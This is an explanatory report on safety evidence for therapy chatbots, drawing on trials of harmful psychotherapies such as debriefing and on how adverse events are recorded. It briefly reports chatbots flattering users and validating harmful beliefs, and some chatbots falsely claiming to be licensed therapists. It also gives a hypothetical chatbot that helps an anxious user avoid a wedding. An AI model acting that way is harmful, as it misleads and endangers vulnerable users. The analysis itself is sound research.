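# Safety Evidence Standards for AI Systems That Imitate Therapists

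## What is an AI system that imitates a therapist, and what counts as evidence that it is safe?

A therapy chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use, or that a company offers, as a source of psychological treatment. Some are purpose-built for mental health and marketed that way. Others are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people also turn to when they are anxious or low. Millions of Americans now use one or the other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices as well as drugs. As of November 2026, it had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots hold an FDA designation that speeds up review, but the designation does not guarantee approval.

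The FDA authorises some mental health software. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. The app had results from a large, late-stage (phase 3) trial, and patients use it alongside care from a clinician. Chatbots have reached far more people without going through FDA clearance.

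Estimates of the share of people who use AI for mental health support range from under 3% to about a third, probably because pollsters asked different people different questions. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from an AI tool in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29, and 30% among people without health insurance, compared with 14% among those with it. Much of this use was closer to looking up information than to therapy. About 11% of all adults had asked for advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion.

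*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. A similar survey a year earlier had put the figure at 13.1%, according to the research institute RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Almost the same share of the age group, 19.8%, reported receiving professional counselling.

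The low figure comes from a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, described by Dolan (2026) in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*. Only 2.7% said they used chatbots for this purpose, and nearly all of them were also getting help elsewhere. RAND asked a much broader question, about any advice sought when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", so the gap between the countries may be smaller than it looks. At the high end, Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study that counted only adults who already used generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. That last figure matters more for safety than any of the totals, because it means that many users were already at high risk.

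### Four kinds of system

The oldest therapy chatbots follow a script. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and turning them into questions. Woebot, which launched in 2017, was much more elaborate, but it was still scripted. Its staff wrote the lines, and software chose among them. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, explains in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that the program kept reminding users that it was a robot, that it was not a crisis service and that no human was reading their messages as they wrote. The safety of a scripted system is much easier to check because a clinician can read everything it will ever say.

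Nobody can do that with a language model, because it composes a new reply each time. Developers can, however, fine-tune one (train it further) on therapy dialogue. The best-known example is Therabot, from a team at Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson, one of its developers, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that such tools need "high-quality, evidence-based data (not just scraping the Internet)", and that psychologists and psychiatrists worked extensively on Therabot.

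It takes much less work to tell a general-purpose model to act as a therapist. The user can type the instruction, or a company can place it out of sight in an app that runs on somebody else's model. The instruction changes the manner of the replies more dependably than their quality. Researchers have found that chatbots routinely break the ethical standards of mental health care even with a prompt to use evidence-based techniques, as Eck (2026) reports in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*

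Companion characters on services such as Character.AI and Replika offer friendship or romance, and sometimes also claim a profession. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of an expert panel held in January 2026, reports that some chatbots have told users they were licensed nurses and therapists.

Experts disagree about how much these differences matter. Sabine Wilhelm, a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Eck that tools developed by clinicians for patients and general-purpose chatbots are "two very different things". Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science takes nearly the opposite view of companions in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It concludes that separating them from other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship makes no sense for policy, since the risks come from the underlying language model and from design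 features such as flattery and the prolonging of conversations. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and his colleagues found that smaller models fine-tuned for mental health currently have no meaningful advantage in safety or performance over larger general ones. If that holds up, the label "designed for mental health" reflects what a product's maker intended and is very weak evidence about how the product affects users.

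Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends partly on its intended purpose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a digital mental health medical device as a product "intended to" diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, among other medical purposes. Two chatbots could therefore give identical replies even though only one is a medical device.

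### What the training rewards

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a passage of text into a probability for each word, or often each fragment of a word, that might come next. During training, engineers feed it passages from books, websites and other sources. At each point in a passage, the model assigns its probabilities and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually then have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce the kind that people rate highly. GAO lists such reward signals among the settings that companies must adjust if they want a chatbot to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree).

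Imitation training applies the same procedure to therapy. The model learns from transcripts or sample dialogues to predict what the therapist says next. Suppose a patient says that she has not slept properly since her husband left, and the therapist in the transcript answers, "That sounds exhausting. What goes through your mind at night?" The higher the probability the model gave those words, the better it scores. The training objective does not measure whether the patient slept better the following month, dropped out of treatment or went into hospital.

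Imitation training directly produces fluent, therapist-like speech, so such speech is evidence only that the training worked. If the therapists in the transcripts helped their patients, and did so through what they said, it is reasonable to expect a system that says similar things to help somewhat too. But both conditions need their own evidence, and a transcript leaves out much of what a therapist does, such as noticing that a patient has lost weight or phoning someone who missed an appointment.

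*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer the user to help. The National Academy of Medicine's panel had earlier credited ChatGPT and Gemini with sharing reliable resources quickly, though it also considered chatbots in general inconsistent in a crisis. Checking whether a reply includes a hotline number does not show whether the user called it.

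Users' ratings are also weak evidence of safety. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND warns that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the National Academy of Medicine that chatbots validate whatever a person is already doing, "which feels very good" but "is not therapy". A system could therefore be rated highly even if it agreed with a patient's harmful beliefs.

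### How a trial separates benefit from harm

Researchers usually test what a treatment does with a randomised trial, in which they decide by chance who gets it. The people who do not get it form the comparison group, and their results are an estimate of what would have happened to the others without the treatment. This comparison is essential in mental health because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many of them feel better a month later whatever they did in between.

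Heinz and colleagues ran such a trial of a generative chatbot with adults who had depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. According to Xi's (2026) summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, the chatbot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. This comparison does not show how the chatbot would have done against a human therapist.

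A result like that is a finding about efficacy, meaning whether the treatment produces the intended benefit under the conditions of the trial. Safety is a separate finding, and an average improvement can hide harm to some users. If 100 people use a chatbot, and 90 improve by six points on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, while the other ten get worse by ten points, the average improvement is 4.4 points. Torous told Eck that psychiatrists in many settings regard a four-point fall on that scale as clinically significant, so this chatbot would pass as effective even though a tenth of its users ended up much worse. Researchers would have to look at individual patients to see the deterioration, which means a worsening larger than measurement error would explain. They would also need the comparison group to show whether those ten would have got worse without the chatbot.

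Researchers therefore have to look for harm deliberately, by monitoring adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted occurrence in a person during treatment or a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is serious if it involves death, danger to life, admission to hospital, lasting disability or something comparable. The definitions leave out cause because the person who records an event can rarely judge what caused it. Many chatbot studies have not monitored adverse events. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a systematic review in which only two trials had explicitly done so, though it adds that more recent studies have begun to.

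Counts of adverse events mean little without a base rate, which is how often the event happens in a population regardless of treatment. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. At the general US suicide rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a group of that size would include about 210 suicides in a year even if no chatbot were involved. If each person used Woebot for only a month, about 17 suicides would still be expected during use, in addition to other serious events such as heart attacks and car crashes. Some serious events almost certainly happened without the company hearing of them. Its safety operation was unusually thorough, and an outside physician chaired its safety committee. But to detect events outside formal studies, it relied largely on reviews of worrying transcripts and on user messages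 and follow-up surveys, which users who had died could not send or complete.

The alarming numbers also have to be read against base rates. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that include explicit signs of potential suicide planning, a figure that Torous presented to Congress the following month. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them would be in that state even if it had no effect on anyone. JCOTS cites the *New York Times*, which documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbots within a year. These cases are a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. They cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many such crises reporters missed or how many would have occurred anyway.

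### Before release and after

Developers and researchers gather premarket evidence before a product goes on sale and postmarket evidence while people are using it. When the FDA (2026) asked the public in August for views on regulating generative AI in medical devices, it listed premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring as separate topics. Jacobson wants randomised trials to test safety as well as efficacy, followed by continued collection of data from ordinary use, which covers kinds of people and circumstances that a trial does not. There is currently not much of either kind of evidence. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or the companies' own disclosures.

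Before release, developers can test a system with simulated conversations, review by clinicians and trials with a limited number of volunteers. A safety standard needs to specify what they should have to show with these tools and what can be learned only after release. A trial of 300 people will most likely miss a harm that affects one user in 50,000, but the same harm would affect about 160 of the 8.2 million young Americans in the estimate by McBain and colleagues. Someone would still have to connect those cases with a chatbot, and 63% of the young people who had asked one for mental health advice had told no one about it.

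## How did researchers learn that some talking treatments do harm?

Talking treatments also reached the public long before anyone tested their safety. Psychology has no equivalent of the FDA, so a therapist who invents a new method can start using it on patients right away. Early research gave little cause for alarm. It mostly compared group averages, and people who had therapy seemed to end up about as well as people who had none.

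In 1966 the American psychologist Allen Bergin looked more closely at seven of those studies. According to *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010), he noticed that most of the untreated people had improved a little, whereas the treated people ranged from much better to much worse, and these extremes had largely cancelled out in the average. By 1971 Bergin had collected 30 studies in which some treated patients deteriorated more than comparable untreated ones. Psychologists focused on the improvements, which were the first objective evidence that therapy could help people more than time alone. The deterioration got much less attention, and by then nobody could determine which patients had deteriorated or why.

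Four decades later, the subject still received little attention. *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (Lilienfeld, 2007) found that about two and a half of the 821 pages in the field's leading handbook covered adverse effects. Lilienfeld, a psychologist at Emory University, thought the profession should put finding harmful treatments ahead of ranking effective ones, because most established therapies work roughly equally well and ranking them helps patients little. He also thought it would probably be easier to persuade therapists to drop a few techniques than to change their whole way of working.

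### Lilienfeld's list

Lilienfeld classes a therapy as potentially harmful if it meets three conditions: it has demonstrably harmed clients or other people, such as their relatives; the harm lasts, rather than being a temporary flare-up of symptoms during treatment; and independent research teams have replicated the finding. The second condition is needed because some good treatments make symptoms worse at first. Perhaps 10 to 20% of people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) get worse for a while when a therapist starts exposing them to what they fear, then improve as fast as everybody else.

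This definition of harm includes recovering more slowly than one would have without treatment. It excludes the time and money people waste on a useless therapy, because otherwise every treatment except the best would count as harmful.

Twelve treatments made the provisional list. Lilienfeld judged that the first ten below probably harm some people and that the last two possibly do.

| Treatment | Harm | Main evidence |
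|---|---|---|
| Critical incident stress debriefing | More post-traumatic symptoms | Randomised trials |
| Scared Straight programmes | Worse conduct problems | Randomised trials |
| Facilitated communication | False accusations of child abuse | Case reports |
| Attachment therapies such as "rebirthing" | Death and serious injury of children | Case reports |
| Recovered-memory techniques | False memories of trauma | Case reports |
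| Therapy that seeks out multiple personalities | New "personalities" | Case reports |
| Grief counselling after normal bereavement | More depressive symptoms | Meta-analysis |
| Expressive-experiential therapies | Stronger painful emotions | Randomised trials |
| Boot camps for conduct disorder | Worse conduct problems | Meta-analysis |
| DARE drug education in schools | More drinking and other substance use | Randomised trials |
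| Peer groups for conduct disorder | Worse conduct problems | Studies without randomisation |
| Relaxation for people prone to panic | Panic attacks | Experiments on single patients |

Four of the entries rest on case reports, which researchers usually treat as weak evidence. Lilienfeld gave them considerable weight when an event was otherwise very rare and repeatedly appeared soon after treatment began. In Colorado in 2000, ten-year-old Candace Newmaker suffocated during a rebirthing session, in which therapists may wrap a child in blankets and squeeze to imitate birth. The cause of her death was clear without a comparison group. Barlow also accepts such cases, but only when the link to treatment is unmistakable, and would otherwise treat one or two cases as anecdote.

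Researchers needed a trial to learn that Scared Straight did harm. The programme took teenagers at risk of offending into prisons to frighten them out of crime, and it spread after a well-publicised documentary in 1979. Three years later, in a randomised trial of the original New Jersey programme, participants were arrested more often than teenagers who had not taken part. According to a later review of seven controlled studies, which Lilienfeld cites, the programmes raised the odds of offending by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. Researchers would very likely have missed this if they had only asked the teenagers about their mood or whether the visit had made an impression on them.

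### Why harm is hard to see

Besides averages, Lilienfeld describes dropout as an obstacle. Patients whom a treatment is hurting may stop coming, and researchers who analyse only those who stayed will make the treatment look better than it is. The remedy is to analyse all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they finished, although researchers still have to make assumptions about those they lost track of. Researchers also sometimes exclude the patients who matter most for detecting harm. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 trials, one of which had excluded people who showed "undue distress" during the treatment session.

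What researchers find also depends on whom they ask. In classic research on encounter groups, a form of intense group therapy, members noticed deterioration in one another that the leaders did not see. Researchers who do find harm in a trial may be reluctant to publish a result that contradicts what they set out to show. Other teams may be unwilling to repeat the trial because it would expose more people to a treatment that seems to hurt them. Lilienfeld saw no straightforward way around this last problem, which makes the requirement that harm be replicated harder to meet.

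The most common mistake, though, is to leave out a comparison group. Estimates of how many clients get worse during therapy mostly fall between 3% and 10%, and reach 10% or even 15% in treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, 12 leading experts on therapy outcomes largely agreed that about 10% of clients get worse "as a result of therapy". But the figures can't show that therapy was the cause, because some people would have got worse anyway, either because they lost a job or because their illness was taking its usual course.

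Suppose that 8 of every 100 people in therapy deteriorate. If 12 of every 100 similar people deteriorate without therapy, the treatment has on balance spared four people. If only three do, it has made at least five people worse. Researchers need the untreated group to distinguish these cases, because the 8% rate is the same in both. The comparison still shows only the net effect, so a treatment that spared four people overall might have spared six and harmed two.

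Lilienfeld could find few good estimates of this kind in 2007. Researchers have since pooled individual patients' records from trials of internet-delivered therapy and found that deterioration was less common among people who got the treatment than among those who did not. This is reassuring about those programmes, which were mostly structured courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, but the finding does not apply to a system that composes its own replies.

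A deterioration rate can also understate harm. Someone who improves by five points on a symptom scale, but would have improved by ten without treatment, is worse off because of the treatment but isn't counted as having deteriorated.

Researchers have also asked patients directly. In 2012 a national audit of state-funded therapy for anxiety and depression in England and Wales sent questionnaires to almost 77,000 people who were in treatment or had recently finished. Only about a fifth replied. Of the roughly 14,300 who answered the relevant question, about 5% agreed that they had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment", and nearly 8% more were unsure. About 12% of Asian patients and 10% of Black patients reported lasting bad effects, compared with 5% of white patients. The share was also higher among people who felt they had received too little information about the therapy beforehand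 (8%, against 5% of those who felt well informed).

The question can pick up harms that a symptom scale would miss, such as lost self-esteem. The overall rate was 5%, but it varied considerably between groups. The people who replied may have been unusually pleased or aggrieved, and many were still in treatment, so they could hardly know how long the effects would last. Patients who blame therapy for feeling worse also cannot know what would have happened without it, just as a researcher cannot know without a comparison group.

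### Debriefing

Critical incident stress debriefing shows how these problems can combine. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed it in the 1980s for groups of emergency workers who had been through a traumatic event. In a single session, usually one to three days later, facilitators led the group through what had happened and what members had thought and felt. They then described the stress symptoms members might expect and suggested ways to cope. Facilitators discouraged people from leaving once a session had begun.

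Debriefing seemed sensible because if PTSD develops in the weeks after a trauma, stepping in early might prevent it, and talking about a horror seemed healthier than bottling it up. Employers also thought debriefing might protect them from lawsuits. Practitioners soon extended it from emergency crews to crash victims, burns patients, jurors in disturbing murder trials and many others, often treating people individually. Rose and colleagues report that it became compulsory for bank employees in Britain and Australia after a traumatic incident, and in some British police forces. Yet the earliest published trials they could pool date from 1996, 13 years after Mitchell first described the method.

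One of those trials took place at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. Researchers randomly assigned 106 people admitted after road accidents to either a debriefing of about an hour or no intervention. They measured intrusive memories and avoidance with the Impact of Event Scale, on which a higher score is worse. *Should we debrief and counsel people who have had psychological shock?* (Del Mar, 2002) reports that after four months the debriefed group's average score had risen from 15 to 16, while the other group's had fallen from 15 to 13.

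Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed up 61 of the patients three years after the accident. The difference in average scores on this scale between patients who had been debriefed and those who had not was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the average combined people who might have needed help with people who would have been fine regardless, so they looked separately at patients who had scored 24 or more at the outset. Debriefing made no difference among the low scorers. High scorers who had not been debriefed recovered to scores like everyone else's, while those who had been debriefed still had symptoms three years on. This suggests that debriefing harmed the people it was most meant to help.

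A trial with burns patients also suggested that debriefing can do harm. *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997) describes how the researchers enrolled 133 adults and interviewed 110 of them again 13 months later. By then, 26% of the debriefed patients had developed PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. Rose and colleagues reanalysed the trial, counting all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, and found that the odds of PTSD were about 2.5 times as high after debriefing (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.1).

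Both results are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. The Oxford trial had about 17 high scorers across its two groups, and the debriefed patients there happened to be in worse shape from the start, with a median hospital stay of eight days against four for the rest. The debriefed burns patients also began with more severe injuries and higher symptom scores. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, report that adjusting for these differences made the harm disappear in the burns trial and left it only marginally significant in Oxford. The debriefed Oxford patients also reported more pain three years later, even after Mayou and colleagues adjusted for the severity of their injuries. An hour's conversation seems unlikely to cause lasting pain, so the groups may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed.

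Better evidence came from an Amsterdam trial that tested the parts of debriefing separately. *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues, 2006) randomly assigned 236 trauma survivors to a session focused on reliving the emotions, a session focused on information about symptoms, or no session. Overall, the three groups did equally well. But among people who were already very keyed up (jumpy, sleepless, constantly on guard), those who had the emotional session had more PTSD symptoms six weeks later than those who had no session. The difference did not show up at six months, so it would not meet Lilienfeld's test of lasting harm. It does fit the suggestion that dwelling on a trauma too soon can overwhelm some people, or make them brood when they would otherwise have begun to put it behind them.

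The Amsterdam figures also help explain why so many people said debriefing had helped them. On a PTSD interview scored out of 68, the emotional group's average fell from 19.9 to 10.2 within six months. Anyone whose symptoms had halved since their one session could reasonably credit it. But the average also fell among people who had no session, from 17.7 to 9.6. Most trauma survivors get better on their own, and those who were debriefed can't see how they would have done without it. Therapists can make the same mistake. Lilienfeld adds that many of them overestimate how often trauma leads to PTSD, so they blame the trauma when a client does badly and credit the debriefing when a client does well.

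Researchers can also misjudge a treatment when they leave out a comparison group. Stileman and Jones reviewed 21 studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work. In the studies that only measured people before and after, symptoms fell by 1.78 standard deviations, which would be an enormous benefit if debriefing had caused it. In the randomised trials, the benefit was 0.05 standard deviations, close to nothing.

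Supporters of debriefing object that the Oxford and burns trials tested something else, because the sessions were short, some of the people running them had little training, and the participants were individual members of the public instead of teams who worked together. This is a fair objection to extending the finding of harm to all debriefing. Stileman and Jones did not find that debriefing harmed workers, but they did not find a consistent benefit either, although a small one appeared when they looked at single sessions alone. The evidence is good enough to conclude that individual debriefing does not prevent PTSD, and it raises a serious suspicion that such debriefing hurts a vulnerable minority. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. The body that issues clinical guidance in England now advises against offering debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD.

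### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Lilienfeld drew up the list before psychologists discovered how many of their published findings fail when the experiment is repeated. Williams, Botanov and colleagues re-examined the studies behind the list in *Potentially harmful therapies*, using four checks developed largely in response to that problem.

The simplest check was whether a paper had reported its statistics correctly. Readers can usually recalculate from the published numbers whether a result was significant, and sometimes they get a different answer. The second check was statistical power, the probability that a study of a given size would detect a real effect. A comparison of 17 people has very little power to detect anything but a huge effect, and when such a study does find an effect, it tends to exaggerate the size.

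The third check compares the number of significant results with the number expected from the studies' power. If ten studies each had a 30% chance of detecting a harm, about three should have detected it. If nine report detecting it, then probably some failures went unpublished, or the researchers tried several analyses and kept the one that worked. The last check is a Bayesian index, which measures how much better the data fit the hypothesis that a therapy harms people than the hypothesis that it does nothing or helps. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this index can distinguish evidence that a treatment is harmless from a lack of evidence.

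Williams and colleagues found evidence that some of the therapies do harm, but most of their measures were ambiguous. The support for including grief counselling, for example, was weak. Lilienfeld cited an estimate that 38% of clients would have been better off without it, which other researchers later disputed.

Ambiguous results do not show that the treatments are safe. Small trials designed to show a benefit are poor at detecting harm to a minority of participants, so they would often give unclear results whether or not the harm was real. The reassessment is a good reason to stop citing the list as settled fact, but not to make anyone attend a debriefing. Lilienfeld had also warned against assuming that treatments missing from the list were safe, since there were more than 500 brands of psychotherapy and most had never been tested in a controlled trial.

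Alex Williams, who led the reassessment, told the University of Kansas (2021) that psychologists had thought too little about whether some therapies hurt people unintentionally. Lilienfeld believed that nearly everyone who practised the treatments on the list meant well. Debriefing also had a sensible rationale and grateful participants, but none of this helped anyone predict the trial results. Young people who call a chatbot's advice helpful are in much the same position as the people who praised their debriefing. They may be right, but they cannot know how they would have felt without it. A more faithful imitation of therapists would not have solved the problem either, because a model trained on the words of expert debriefers would have learned to debrief people.

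## How are harms defined and recorded in trials of therapy and of chatbots?

Researchers discovered the problem with debriefing because the symptoms that seemed to get worse were post-traumatic ones, which they were already measuring. To find harms that symptom scales don't cover, researchers have to record adverse events, which means deciding beforehand what counts as an adverse event and how they will learn of it.

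Trials of therapy and of chatbots borrowed their definitions of harm from drug trials. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* (Allan, Ward and colleagues, 2024) quotes international guidelines that describe an adverse event as an "untoward medical occurrence" in someone taking a medicine. That definition works for a rash or a failing liver, which are unwelcome whatever the drug is for. It works less well for a pounding heart in a patient who steps into a lift for the first time in years, because facing that fear is her treatment.

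Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, asked a panel of researchers, clinicians and regulatory consultants about distress during therapy. Of the 18 who completed the final round, 16 agreed that short-term distress from working on painful experiences is part of therapy and should not count as an adverse event. But 15 also wanted researchers to monitor it because it can lead to lasting harm. Nobody can tell at the time whether distress will last, so it seems safer to record all of it and classify it later by how long it lasted.

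The medical definition also misses harms that no doctor would write down. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, a plan for a systematic review, mentions dependence on the therapist, stigma and trouble in relationships. People may disagree about whether even these are harms. For example, a husband may resent his wife's reliance on her therapist while she finds it a comfort. Delayed care is harder still to record because it doesn't happen on a particular day. Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, warn that people who use an ineffective digital treatment may put off getting a better one. Lilienfeld left wasted time off his list of harms, but for someone who is becoming suicidal, a three-month delay is much worse than a waste of time.

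### Linden's classification

Michael Linden, a psychiatrist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, devised a way to separate what happens during therapy from what therapy causes. It begins with a list of unwanted events, his term for adverse events. In *Definition und entscheidungsschritte in der bestimmung und Erfassung von nebenwirkungen von Psychotherapie*, Linden, Strauß and colleagues call an event unwanted if people would rather do without it if they could. The pounding heart in the lift therefore goes on the list, as would a scar after a necessary operation.

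Next, someone judges whether the treatment caused the event. If it did, the event is an adverse treatment reaction, which is classed as a side effect if the treatment was correct and as a malpractice reaction if it was not.

For *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018) studied 100 therapists, each of whom described one current patient. When the interviewer asked about unwanted events, 74 therapists were not aware of any. The interviewer then took the therapists through a checklist of 17 areas, such as symptoms, family and work, and they reported 372 unwanted events in 98 of the 100 patients.

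In the study by Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues, each event's link to therapy was rated on a five-point scale from "definitely unrelated" to "definitely related". The study counted only events with the top rating as side effects, which left 57 events in 43 patients. Including those rated "rather related" and "most probably related" would have raised the total to about 153. The choice of cutoff alone can therefore nearly triple a trial's count of side effects.

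Suppose a man with social anxiety tells a chatbot that he is dreading his sister's wedding. The chatbot replies that he has every right to protect his peace, and offers to write an apology for missing it. He sends the apology and feels relieved. His sister stops answering his calls, and two weeks later he is sleeping badly.

The rift and the bad sleep both go on the list of unwanted events. The rift followed from a message that the chatbot suggested and wrote, so "most probably related" seems fair, although he might have stayed at home anyway. The cause of the bad sleep is harder to judge, particularly if he has slept badly before. The treatment was incorrect, because therapists usually help people with social anxiety to face what they fear in manageable steps, and the chatbot helped him avoid it. That makes the rift a malpractice reaction. If the chatbot had helped him plan to go for an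 hour, and he had had a panic attack at the reception, the attack would have been a side effect of correct treatment.

The distinction is less useful for chatbots than for therapists. In therapy, it stops people from blaming a method for one practitioner's misconduct. But a chatbot's bad advice comes from the same product as its good advice, and the next user may get it too. A chatbot trial should therefore count both kinds of reaction against the product. Developers will still want to tell them apart, since they can try to fix bad advice but may have to accept some panic attacks.

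### The Negative Effects Questionnaire

Linden's checklist needs a therapist to fill it in, and many chatbot users do not have one. Patients can complete the Negative Effects Questionnaire themselves. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues developed it in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (2016) by testing 60 items on 653 people in Sweden and keeping 32. The items cover symptoms, the quality of the treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and a sense of failure.

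Each item has three parts. The patient first says whether something happened, for example "I had more problems with my sleep". If it did, the patient rates how badly it affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and then says whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it. Someone who slept worse, was moderately affected and blames the treatment would score 2 on that item.

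More than a third of the respondents reported that unpleasant memories had resurfaced, and similar shares reported more stress or more anxiety. About 11% thought they had become dependent on their treatment, and 15% had experienced suicidal thoughts. These figures can't be used to estimate how common such effects are among patients in general, because 464 of the 653 respondents had responded to a newspaper article or radio programme about the negative effects of therapy.

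Among the 32 items, average impact was lowest for suicidal thoughts (1.1 out of 4) and highest for poor-quality treatment (2.8). Ranking harms by these scores would therefore put suicidal thoughts last. Researchers need to check the suicide item separately, and soon enough to help participants who report such thoughts.

The questionnaire also fits chatbots poorly in some ways. Rozental and colleagues dropped a group of items about internet treatment, such as dissatisfaction with the user interface, because answers to them were only weakly related to answers to the rest. That is a good reason to leave items out of a scale, but the problems they describe can still matter. Another item treats the patient's not forming a closer relationship with the therapist as a negative effect, though with a chatbot the closeness may be the problem.

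### How often do researchers record harm?

Most therapy trials have made little attempt to define or record harms. Jonsson and colleagues reviewed 132 trials of psychological treatments and found that only 28 (21%) showed any sign of having monitored adverse events, according to *Iatrogenic harm from psychological therapies*. *Influencing Factors and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Side Effects in Psychotherapy* reports that only 3% of the trials described any adverse events.

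Another review began after a committee halted recruitment into a British trial of therapy for personality disorder. In *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, Duggan and colleagues (2014) reviewed 82 trials that the National Institute for Health Research had funded between 1995 and 2013. None of the final reports on psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event. In *Frequency of reporting of adverse events in randomized controlled trials*, Vaughan, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) found that the odds of a paper mentioning adverse events were between 9 and 21 times as high for medication as for psychotherapy.

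Trials of digital treatments have a mixed record of reporting adverse events. Hall and colleagues describe a review of 23 trials from a public registry, of which 69% had published some statement about identifying adverse events. Only 26% gave the number of events in their main findings, and 17% examined whether the treatment caused them. *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* (Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events.

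Self-help programmes for young people are a particular worry because there is often no therapist to notice when a user is in trouble. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*. Twelve studies described how the researchers had looked for adverse events and eight reported what they found, but only four did both. Three more implied that the programme had done no harm without explaining how the researchers had checked.

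Harms are defined and monitored less well in studies of generative chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built systems, none of which defined an adverse event. Only two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events. One was a trial of a generative version of Woebot, whose researchers noted four instances of undesired behaviour and no serious harm. The other was the Therabot trial, in which staff stepped in 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it gave inappropriate medical advice.

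Researchers need to record bad medical advice, which is a fault in the product, separately from adverse events, which happen to a person. One user may ignore a dangerous reply and come to no harm, while another may gradually get worse over hundreds of replies that would each look fine to a reviewer.

### Judging whether the treatment was to blame

Allan and colleagues assembled an unusually large set of judgements about what caused adverse events. They asked 169 study authors for adverse event records from research on digital treatments for psychosis, such as symptom-tracking apps. Thirty-four shared data, and 18 of those datasets contained events, with 593 reports from studies with 1,600 participants. The original researchers had judged that 29 of the events (4.9%) were related to the treatment or to taking part in the study. Some people had become more distressed or more psychotic while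 using an app, and one felt so overwhelmed by it that they needed hospital care.

The low share, which Allan and colleagues take as support for the safety of these treatments, is weak evidence. The records contained no judgement about cause for 329 of the 593 reports, so the 29 make up about 11% of the assessed events. The team that tested an app called EMPOWER in a trial with 73 people judged all 11 of its events to be related to the app or the phone. Eisner, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis*, found that this team had the most comprehensive monitoring procedure of any they collected, so it may have looked harder than the others.

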